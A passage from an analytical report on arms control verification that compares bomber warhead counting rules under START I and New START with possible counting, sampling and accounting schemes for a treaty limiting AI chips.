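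START I also included rules to protect these counts. Each side had to exhibit its cruise-missile bombers so that the other could check how many missiles they were equipped to carry. Neither side could put more than one warhead on a cruise missile. Cruise missiles had to be stored at least 100 km from the bases of nuclear bombers that counted as one warhead each.

New START counted every deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. In *The “New START” Agreement* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, worked out the effect for the American bombers of the time, assuming a maximum of 20 weapons on a B-52 and 16 on a B-2. The START I column below shows the count under the older rule for comparison, on the assumption that every B-52 was equipped for cruise missiles.

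| Aircraft | Number | Possible load | Counted under START I | Counted under New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-52 | 44 | 880 | 440 | 44 |
| B-2 | 16 | 256 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 1,136 | 456 | 60 |

START I would have counted 40 percent of the bombers' possible load, and New START counted 5 percent. Under New START, the 60 bombers would have used 60 of the 1,550 permitted warheads and left 1,490 for missiles. With fully loaded bombers, the United States could have had 2,626 warheads ready for use while complying with the limit. That is more than the 2,200 the Moscow Treaty of 2002 had allowed each side.

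The gap between counted and actual warheads was larger in absolute terms under START I because the forces were larger. The Congressional Budget Office expected the counting rules to let the United States keep about 10,500 strategic warheads under a limit of 6,000 (Reischauer 1991). The United States had 12,900 at the time and already planned to cut to 11,500, so the treaty would remove only about 1,000 more. A limit of 6,000 actual warheads would have required a further cut of more than 40 percent.

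### Why both sides accepted the bomber rule

The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives two reasons for counting one warhead per bomber. Neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so counting actual loads, as New START did for missiles, would have given zero. But crews could load the weapons stored on or near the air bases, so one per bomber was a compromise between zero and the full load. A low number was acceptable because bombers take hours to reach their targets, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack.

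The difficulty of inspection also mattered, but New START did let inspectors look inside a bomber and see its weapons. An analyst quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) said that they couldn't. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to view a chosen bomber, including its weapons bay and the attachment points under its wings, and to confirm the declared number of nuclear weapons. The owner could put soft covers on the weapons but had to show that any other objects aboard were non-nuclear.

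Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, reported in March 2010 that the United States had wanted to count the actual bomber weapons. According to the American officials he cites, Russia refused because it did not want inspectors in its storage bunkers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests another possible motive, that Russia had never counted stored bomber weapons under the Moscow Treaty and did not want to start.

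Even if bombers are the safer weapon, relying on them could add a danger in a crisis. *U.S. Strategic Forces Under the Prospective START Treaty* (Scouras 1991), a study for the US Air Force based on the negotiations as of January 1990, examined several forces that the United States could build under the treaty. Those that made most use of the lenient bomber rules tended to depend most on being put on alert before an attack, since few bombers were ready to take off on an ordinary day. In a crisis, a government with such a force would have a strong reason to put its bombers on alert, which the other side might take for preparation to attack. Scouras thought that keeping more bombers on alert in ordinary times would reduce the problem.

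### Reductions on paper

Kristensen called New START's rule "fake". He estimated that it would leave out about 450 of the 2,100 strategic warheads that the United States then deployed, and about 860 of Russia's 2,600. Together, the omitted warheads outnumbered those of all the other nuclear-armed states combined. His figure for the United States is lower than Ford's because he estimated the weapons available for the bombers, while Ford added up what the aircraft could carry.

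The rule also removed an incentive to move weapons out of bomber bases. Under the Moscow Treaty, the United States counted the weapons stored at these bases, and over five years it moved many of them to central storage to lower its total. Under New START, it had no treaty reason to do so, because a base with 22 B-52s counted as 22 warheads even if its bunkers held hundreds.

Ford objected mainly to the claim that the treaty had cut warheads by a third. The limit of 1,550 was 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's upper figure of 2,200 but only 9 percent below its lower figure of 1,700, and the actual number could rise if bombers were fully loaded. He wrote that both sides could load many weapons onto their bombers "but the sky wouldn't fall," and he did not object to the counting rule itself.

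The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied to the critics that bombers are slow, that their crews can be recalled, and that the United States had learned from 15 years of START I what Russian bombers could carry. It also quoted the former diplomat Steven Pifer, who pointed out that American policy had been lenient toward bombers for about 40 years.

These replies don't fully answer Kristensen, because New START had no separate limit on missile warheads. If the treaty had counted the roughly 510 American bomber weapons in his estimate, only 1,040 of the 1,550 permitted warheads would have been left for missiles, instead of 1,490. Undercounting the weapons on slow bombers therefore allowed more warheads on fast missiles. However, the negotiators knew this when they chose the limit. With an accurate count of bomber weapons, they would probably have agreed on a limit of about 2,000,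 and the two forces might have looked much the same, so the rule did more harm to public understanding of the treaty than to the military balance.

Sources disagree about which side gained more. In July 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said that any advantage went to the United States, because it had more nuclear-capable bombers. That claim is hard to reconcile with Kristensen's estimate that the rule left out almost twice as many Russian warheads as American ones. It also conflicts with Ford's figures of 60 nuclear-capable American bombers in 2010 and 79 Russian heavy bombers in 2008. At 16 weapons each, the Russian bombers could have carried at most 1,264, close to the 1,136 for American bombers.

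A rule that undercounts a weapon can also encourage a country to build more of it. Scouras described the START I bomber rules as "loopholes" and designed an American force around them, with many bombers, 20 missile submarines and single-warhead ICBMs. In his model of retaliation after a surprise attack, this force delivered only about 500 fewer weapons than the much larger force of 1989. He also asked whether the United States should propose a cap on the cruise missiles each bomber could carry. START I as signed included such a cap, but apart from the overall limit of 1,600 delivery systems, it did not limit bombers that counted as one warhead each.

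In practice, cost and the end of the Cold War outweighed the incentive. In January 1990 the administration planned to buy 132 B-2s, each of which would count as one warhead. By September 1991 it planned to buy only 75, according to Reischauer, and the Air Force ended up with 21.

### Conditions for an acceptable fiction

The bomber case suggests four conditions under which a knowingly inaccurate counting rule is acceptable. These conditions are this report's own and do not come from any treaty or published proposal.

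- Both sides know whether the count is too high or too low, and the most it can be wrong by.
- Neither side gains much more from the inaccuracy than the other.
- Satellites or inspectors can observe whatever the rule counts.
- The rule does not reward building more of what it undercounts.

START I's rule for cruise-missile bombers did well on the first three criteria. It could be wrong by a factor of two at most, the two sides gained almost equally from it, and bombers are easy to see. It also limited the reward for building undercounted bombers, because any beyond the first 150 for the United States or 180 for the Soviet Union counted at their real load. The rule of one warhead per bomber had no such threshold, so the price of bombers, rather than the treaty, limited that reward.

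Negotiators may be drawn to knowingly inaccurate counting rules for AI chips, as they were for bombers, because the true figure is hard to establish. Three hypothetical rules show how the conditions would apply.

**A fixed value for each chip model** applies the type rule to peak speed, counting every H100 as one H100-equivalent however fast its owner runs it. This overstates the work the chips actually do, and may overstate it more for one side than the other. If American developers got 45 percent of peak speed out of their chips and Chinese developers got 30 percent (invented figures), the same allowance would give the Americans 50 percent more computing. The rule would also encourage the use of chips with extra memory, such as the H200, because TPP leaves memory out.

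If a treaty counted every AI rack as 100 H100-equivalents, a thousand racks of 64 H100s each would count as 100,000 when they held only 64,000. If the owner replaced them with a thousand GB200 racks, each worth about 180 H100-equivalents, the count would stay at 100,000 while the actual computing speed rose to about 180,000. The rule would therefore overcount old racks and undercount new ones, which would favour whichever country could buy the newest. It would also encourage manufacturers to fit more computing power into each rack. A ceiling like START I's limit of 20 cruise missiles per US heavy bomber could reduce the error. If no rack could exceed 200 H100-equivalents, the count could be too low by a factor of two at most, but the ceiling would soon forbid the racks that manufacturers most wanted to sell.

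**A flat deduction for failed chips.** A treaty could subtract 1 percent from each country's total to allow for broken chips, without identifying which ones were broken. If 9 percent of chips fail each year, as in Meta's training run, and each is out of service for 30 days, about 0.7 percent are broken at any time. A country with 5 million H100s would deduct 50,000 when about 37,000 were broken, leaving about 13,000 working chips uncounted. Even if no chips failed, at most 50,000 would go uncounted. Owners could not increase the deduction by exaggerating their failures, so inspectors would not have the difficult job of verifying failure claims.

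| Fiction | Size and direction of error known | Similar gains | Easy to observe | No reward for what it undercounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value per model | Mostly | Only if both sides use chips equally well | Yes, with access to the site | Not for chips with extra memory |
| 100 H100-equivalents per rack | No | No | Yes, with access to the site | No |
| 1 percent deduction for failures | Yes | Yes, in proportion to stock | Nothing extra to observe | Yes |

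The flat deduction is the best of the three, provided it applies to the current total and does not remove chips from the register. If a country could remove 1 percent of its chips from the register each year without proving they were gone, almost 5 percent of the original stock would be missing from it after five years.

### How much accuracy a limit needs

Whether 5 percent is a serious gap depends on how deep the cut is. Suppose two countries agree to reduce their chips by 90 percent, but one of them has 5 percent of its original stock that nobody ever counted. It keeps the permitted 10 percent and the hidden 5 percent, so it has 15 percent of its original stock, half as much again as intended. The general rule is:

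Excess over the intended stock = share never counted ÷ share allowed to remain

The table applies this to an original stock of 10 million H100-equivalents, of which 500,000 were never counted. The last column gives the largest uncounted share that would keep the excess within 10 percent.

| Cut | Intended stock | Actual stock | Excess | Uncounted share for a 10% excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000,000 | 9,500,000 | 6% | 9% |
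| 50% | 5,000,000 | 5,500,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 75% | 2,500,000 | 3,000,000 | 20% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 99% | 100,000 | 600,000 | 500% | 0.1% |

(If the 90 percent cut applied only to the declared 9.5 million, the country would keep 1.45 million, or 45 percent too many.)

A gap of 5 percent is plausible, since Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million AI chips to remain untraced, almost exactly 5 percent of their world total. The uncertainty about China's own production may be greater, since estimates of Huawei's 2025 output by SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differ by 50 percent. A count of this quality would be good enough for a freeze at present levels or a cut of 10 percent, but poor for a cut of 90 percent.

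Inaccurate counting rules also matter more as limits fall. Under the rule that counts each bomber as one warhead, Ford's 60 bombers could carry 1,076 more weapons than they counted for. That is 18 percent of a 6,000-warhead limit, 69 percent of New START's 1,550, and more than twice a limit of 500. Negotiators can offset a known gap by lowering the ceiling or changing the rule, but they can't adjust a ceiling for hidden chips without knowing how many there are.

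Destroying chips in front of inspectors would not solve this, because it only shows how many are gone. SIPRI's chapter *The politics of verification* recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union argued over the same point in 1961, just after signing a statement of principles for disarmament. The American negotiator, John McCloy, insisted that inspectors check both the weapons destroyed and the weapons retained. His Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, accepted strict control over disarmament but rejected control over the remaining weapons, because Moscow regarded such control as a cover for espionage. In the chip example, inspectors working under Zorin's terms would see 8.5 million of the declared 9.5 million H100-equivalents destroyed but could not discover that 1.5 million were left instead of 1 million.

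Soviet officials also held that the amount of inspection should match the amount of disarmament. The table partly supports them, since a rough count can be enough for a small cut. The historical record is mixed. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, finds that oversight in arms control often grows with the risk a weapon poses, but that the number of mechanisms increases more readily with risk than the intrusiveness of inspections does.

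A chip treaty could use the same principle by cutting in stages, as START I did over seven years. The parties might begin with a 10 percent cut based on purchase records and satellite images, and go to 50 percent only after inspectors had reconciled the purchase records with serial numbers. A 90 percent cut would wait until both sides were confident that no more than about 1 percent of the original stock was missing. The search for missing chips should still start at once, because sales records and witnesses are easier to find before anyone has a strong reason to hide chips.

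No count is accurate enough to verify a limit of zero, because even one hidden item would be a violation. The Stimson Center (1997), a Washington research institute, concluded that no inspection system could confirm that every state had given up all its nuclear weapons, but that inspections could reduce the uncertainty until governments were willing to accept the remaining risk. How much risk to accept is a political judgement, which for chips depends on what the hidden ones could do. At half their rated speed, 500,000 H100s could take little over an hour to perform the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues want to prohibit. An uncounted 5 percent would therefore be far too much for a ban on large training runs, even if the treaty required no cut.

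## Whether the rules survive millions of interchangeable chips

Every chip rule considered so far needs a register of chips that both sides trust. A sceptic could argue that nobody can keep such a register, and that missiles were the wrong model from the start. The argument has five premises:

- There are millions of chips, and inspectors can look at only a few of them.
- One chip can stand in for another, so a count can come out right when chips are missing.
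- Chips in different places can work on the same job, so the number in each place means little.
- Private companies own the chips, keep their work secret and replace the hardware within a few years.
- A missile matters because a country has it, whereas a chip matters because of what somebody runs on it.

### Eighteen inspections and twenty million chips

Ten of New START's 18 yearly inspections could go to bases with deployed weapons. If Russia had used all ten in 2017 to open one missile each, it would have checked about 1.5 percent of the 660 deployed American missiles and bombers. If the United States had overloaded one missile in twenty, Russia would have had a 40 percent chance of finding an overloaded one in ten random picks that year. If it had overloaded one in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10 percent. Inspections alone therefore never gave either side much statistical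 confidence.

Checking 1.5 percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would mean testing 300,000 chips a year. But inspectors don't need to test a fixed share. If a share *p* of the chips on a register is faulty (missing, swapped or tampered with), each random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent gives the number of checks for 95 percent confidence of finding at least one fault:

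Checks needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Faulty share | Faulty chips in a stock of 20 million | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | 5,990 |
| 0.001% | 200 | 299,572 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the stock, but a larger stock still requires more checks because the chips needed for a violation make up a smaller share of it. Baker ran a similar calculation for a deliberately enormous stock of 2.5 billion chips. He assumed that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and found that a 90 percent chance of detection would require 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. He estimated that this burden, relative to the size of the world economy, would be less than ten times that of the International Atomic Energy Agency's existing inspections. For today's stock and a violation of 10,000 chips,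 his formula gives about 4,600 checks.

At ten minutes each (a guess), 6,000 checks would take one inspector about six months. Getting access to the chips is harder, because the formula assumes a random sample from the whole register. Suppose a country has 5 million chips at 100 sites, and all the faulty ones are at one site. If inspectors visit 18 sites at random, they have an 18 percent chance of including that site, however many chips they test at the others. To get the confidence in the table, they would have to visit nearly all 100 sites. That is far more visits than New START's quota allows, but far fewer than the roughly 2,900 field inspections the IAEA carried out each year in 2019 and 2020.

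A more serious limit of sampling is that every check starts from a declared record. If a country registers 5 million chips and hides another 500,000, inspectors could test all 5 million, find every one in place and learn nothing about the hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, they see only the computing power that its owners choose to show.

The best response is to stop chips from reaching hidden sites. Baker's sketch includes at least two checks on every route to those sites. If a plant under-reports its output, for example, inspectors could catch it with meters on the chipmaking machines, records of its material purchases, or monitors at the gate. Further checks, such as challenge inspections and informants, are meant to find chips that have already arrived. He counts at least five layers in all and considers several of them highly reliable,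 but he bases that judgment on nuclear precedents rather than trials at a chip plant. Production checks also would not detect chips hidden before the treaty began.

### Borrowed chips and copied serial numbers

An owner who has moved 2,000 chips to a secret site could borrow 2,000 others before an inspection and put them in the empty slots, so that a simple count would be correct. A register of serial numbers prevents this, because inspectors can ask for particular chips, as they could ask for particular missiles under New START.

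The remedy works only if nobody can copy a chip's identity. A printed label is easy to forge, so a better identifier is a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, which lets it answer a random challenge in a way no other chip can. Each NVIDIA H100 already has one. An inspector could in principle challenge thousands of chips over a network in the time it takes to pull one server out of a rack.

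The same key could show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply:

Greatest possible distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 km of the server. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. A 4-millisecond reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that a chip registered in Malaysia is not in China, but it would not identify the building.

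If the owner extracts the key, however, an ordinary computer in Malaysia can respond in place of a chip that is somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand such an attack by a state, and in 2024 they thought secure ones were at least two years away. In March 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their work still described current chip security as not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built location software that customers could choose to install. Optional software may help an honest company find stolen chips, but it is little use against a government that controls the machines.

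Scher and Thiergart propose a tamper-proof enclosure for existing chips. It could also report the chips' location, but producing and fitting it would take about a year on top of the time needed to develop it. Fitting it would require physical access to every chip, so it could not locate chips that are already hidden. Remote checks also cannot reach a chip that is switched off in a warehouse.

Until the keys are secure, the workable method is for inspectors to visit, count the chips and look for tampering, which MIRI compares to START. Scher and Thiergart think a registry backed by random physical checks is technically feasible now. They would add cameras if routine visits were too infrequent to catch chips being moved.

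### Training across distant sites

Chips are less interchangeable in large training runs than the sceptic assumes. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, states that conventional large-scale training depends on a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. A thousand assorted chips in ten cities meet none of these conditions. Two other papers from 2026 test how far developers can do without them.

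*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model on three supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart. One site used NVIDIA chips and the other two used AMD chips. Each site trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps, and a central server then merged the changes. Sites left the run four times, and no training data was lost or used twice.

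The model was clearly worse than one trained at a single site, with a perplexity of 34.7 compared with 28.2 after the same number of steps. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.) A run on two of the sites took almost 20 hours, while the single-site run took under six, though much of the difference came from slower chips and from fast ones waiting for them. In a separate test, merging every 2,000 steps instead of every 100 cut the time spent on exchanges and saving from 32 percent to 3 percent, but less frequent merging lets the copies drift further apart. Palanciyan and colleagues call cross-site training "operational rather than competitive". Their model had 0.6 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as DeepSeek's V3, so the experiment is weak evidence about runs as large as those a treaty would restrict.

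*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google system that divides chips into groups that train separately, while a central program merges updates from whichever groups report in time. Models trained this way performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system did useful work 40 percent of the time with all the chips in one group and 86 percent of the time with 16 groups. The real experiments used thousands of chips, so the advantage at millions has been shown only in simulation.

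Google developed this method to cope with chip failures, not to evade limits. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep improving it, so a treaty that relied on cross-site training staying inefficient would probably not last.

Splitting chips among sites doesn't affect a national cap, since 100,000 chips count the same in one hall as in twenty, but it makes a threshold for each site much weaker. In Scher and Thiergart's example of a run split among 20 data centres, each site would hold 5,000 H100s and draw about 6 MW, as much power as 5,500 American homes. A site that size is too small for satellites to detect reliably, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres.

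For declared sites, the remaining problem is recognising that several small jobs belong to one large one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats a run spread over several firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a secret cluster. By analogy, a treaty could require each training run to have one identifier, under which every site would report the operations it contributed. This would help with honest companies that share a run, but a dishonest company would give each part its own identifier, and inspectors would need network records or the code to connect the parts.

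### Keeping chip accounts like plutonium accounts

Nuclear material may be a better model than missiles, because it too passes through many private plants with legitimate uses. The IAEA checks it with a balance for each accounting area:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In a plant that handles powders or liquids, the difference between recorded and measured material is rarely zero, because measurements are inexact and some material sticks to the equipment. The agency compares this difference with a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a state to make one bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg had built up inside equipment at a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai. The agency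 therefore also relies on seals and cameras.

A data centre would be easier, because chips are separate items that inspectors can count exactly. Here is an invented balance for one site over a year:

| Entry | H100s |
|---|---|
| Opening count | 100,000 |
| Received | +12,000 |
| Sold or sent for repair | −7,500 |
| Destroyed in front of inspectors | −500 |
| Expected closing count | 104,000 |
| Actual closing count | 103,940 |
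| Unaccounted for | 60 |

Some nuclear material can go missing from an inventory because it sticks to pipes during processing, but chips can't be lost this way. If 60 chips are missing, somebody has made a clerical error, stolen them or diverted them, and inspectors can use the serial numbers to identify which 60 to look for.

Whether 60 is a serious loss depends on how long they stay missing. Plutonium goes into a bomb once, but a chip keeps working. An H100 at half its rated speed needs about 23,400 days for the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues would prohibit in a single run. A significant quantity of chips could therefore be defined, again as a construction, by the time between counts:

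Significant quantity = 23,400 ÷ days between counts

With annual counts the threshold is 64 chips, so the site in the example is just below it. The threshold rises to 780 chips with monthly counts and about 3,300 with weekly counts. The IAEA follows similar logic when it checks separated plutonium more often than low-enriched uranium, which would take longer to turn into a weapon. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays much the same from year to year. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, the threshold of 64 chips would have to fall to 21 after one year.

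The nuclear record suggests that careful bookkeeping works at declared sites. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the International Atomic Energy Agency's comprehensive safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, some of Iraq's next to declared ones. Searching for such sites is slow, even with the powers the agency gained later. At the end of 2021, 132 states had accepted those powers, and the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear activities.

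Chips are harder to account for than uranium in one way and easier in another. Enrichment plants release tiny particles that inspectors can collect by wiping nearby surfaces with a cloth, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for chips. But far fewer companies can make an advanced chip than can mine or process uranium. Accountancy also depends on an agreed unit. A kilogram of plutonium needs little interpretation, but a chip balance still needs type rules that set how an H20 compares with an H100.

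### Private owners and short lives

The Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970 and is still deployed. If AI chips last five years, a register of 20 million chips would lose 4 million a year and, unless the stock is shrinking, gain at least as many, for a total of at least 8 million changes a year. By comparison, the United States and Russia exchanged about 25,000 notifications in the first twelve years of New START, according to the State Department.

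Shipping chips in bulk narrows the gap, because one notice can cover a whole shipment. If an average shipment contains 1,000 chips, 8 million changes would require 8,000 notices. That many would overwhelm two small offices that exchange messages by hand, but a database could easily handle them, and owners already need similar records for warranties and tax.

A hidden stock of chips would become more dangerous for several years even as some of the chips failed, at least if the treaty's aim is to keep anyone from reaching a particular level of AI ability. Suppose a country hid a million H100s when the treaty began. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, 910,000 would be left after a year. If algorithms had become three times as efficient by then, those chips could do work that would have taken 2.7 million at the start.

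Nuclear inspections also had to protect commercial secrets, since private companies own many nuclear plants. Baker describes the precautions that made inspections acceptable. Host countries escort inspectors throughout the visit and examine their equipment, and cameras don't send live pictures abroad. A 1998 IAEA history reported no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. Nuclear-armed states also opened some of their commercial plants to inspection, to reassure other states that the rules would not disadvantage their industries.

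Daley doubts that such precautions will be enough for AI. Even summary reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing base is, especially when a rival combines them with satellite images, hiring data and supply-chain records. The rival may learn more from stored reports in a few years, when it has better AI to analyse them. Daley expects a vicious circle in which governments restrict data because they fear spying, and the restrictions raise doubts about compliance, which lead to demands for more access. Better monitoring technology could then make agreement harder.

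His remedy is "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the inspected side verify what leaves the site. He concedes that nobody has shown this is possible against a hostile state.

Daley's test case is an agreement to declare large training runs, for which inspectors might need data on chip use and network traffic. Counting chips requires only each chip's model, serial number and location. This information still reveals where a company is expanding and what it is buying, but satellite images and company accounts already reveal some of that. His objection is therefore much stronger against rules on how owners use chips than against a cap on how many they have.

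### What possession says about use

A chip count can show what a site is unable to do, although the sceptic is right that it does not show what the chips are doing. How useful this is depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed ceilings on the number of operations in a single training run: 10²⁴ from Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ from Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ from Anthony Aguirre and, separately, from Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The table applies these ceilings to a site with 10,000 H100s running at half their rated speed, which provides 3.65 million chip-days a year.

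| Ceiling for one run | Chip-days needed | Share of the site's annual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 23,400 | 0.6% |
| 10²⁵ | 234,000 | 6.4% |
| 10²⁷ | 23.4 million | 640% |

Under the highest ceiling, the chip count alone is enough to show compliance, because the site would need more than six years to break the rule. Under the lowest, the owner would have to account for 99.4 percent of the site's capacity to prove that nothing prohibited had happened. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible method, in which the owner would log every job and inspectors would verify the logs, partly by rerunning some jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The owner would then show that too little chip time was left over for a violation. No such data centre exists, and they expect building one could take years of joint work on security.

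Training across multiple sites weakens the favourable case as well. A hundred sites of this size could together reach 10²⁷ operations in 23 days, so inspectors can clear a single site by counting its chips only if they also know that it isn't being used with others to train a model.

A cap on chip possession restricts the computing available for both training a model and running it, whereas a limit on training covers only the first. Daley points out that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run if its owner gives it more computing time to reason. A cap also spares inspectors from having to judge what the chips are used for, which worries Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is enough to establish a violation, but the same chips can train a medical model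 or a cyberweapon. Inspectors could enforce a cap by counting chips alone, though it would restrict the medical model as well as the cyberweapon.

### Disagreements about the arms control precedent

Baker is the most optimistic of these researchers and expects preparation to make the problems manageable. Scher and Thiergart also think it is feasible to verify many agreements, even soon, if governments are willing to admit inspectors. But they say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research first.

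Two posts from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre reach different conclusions from the same database of arms control agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that 95 percent of the compliance mechanisms in bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors about half the time. They want a new international body for AI that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors mainly when something looked wrong. Unusual readings would trigger inspections automatically, because governments are often reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

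In *Trust but Quantify* (2026), Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, with START I first at 59 and New START second at 57. They attribute strong verification more to political symmetry between the two sides than to the danger of the weapons, and find that multilateral treaties have weaker verification even when the weapons are as dangerous. They expect reporting duties and triggers to carry over to AI, but not deep access to systems and data.

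Both posts came out of a two-day research event, and the scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose. The three highest scores all belong to treaties between Washington and Moscow, so the data can't show whether verification was strong because there were only two parties or because those two were evenly matched rivals. A treaty between the United States and China would also have two parties, but they might not be evenly matched.

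These researchers disagree most about access. Scher and Thiergart treat on-site inspectors as a substitute for technology that isn't ready, while Wan and colleagues expect that kind of access to be the hardest to obtain. Baker's history gives some support to the first view. Governments once considered short-notice IAEA inspections an unacceptable breach of sovereignty but later accepted them, and Washington and Moscow allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. But this progress took decades, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI changes every 6 to 24 months. They also worry about staffing, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 or more. The pay gap matters more for judging the purpose of a training run than for reading serial numbers.

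Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers ways to think about inspection and secrecy, but some of its agreements rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. If the winner of an AI race could keep its lead, the leading country would have no comparable reason to accept limits.

He also recalls that in 1963, during talks between Washington and Moscow on banning all nuclear tests, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven, though neither number came from a seismologist. The talks had other problems too, and the treaty the two sides signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed inspectors. Chip negotiators could calculate that 6,000 random checks on a register of 20 million chips leave a 5 percent chance of finding none of 10,000 faulty ones, but they would still have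 to agree on whether 5 percent is low enough.
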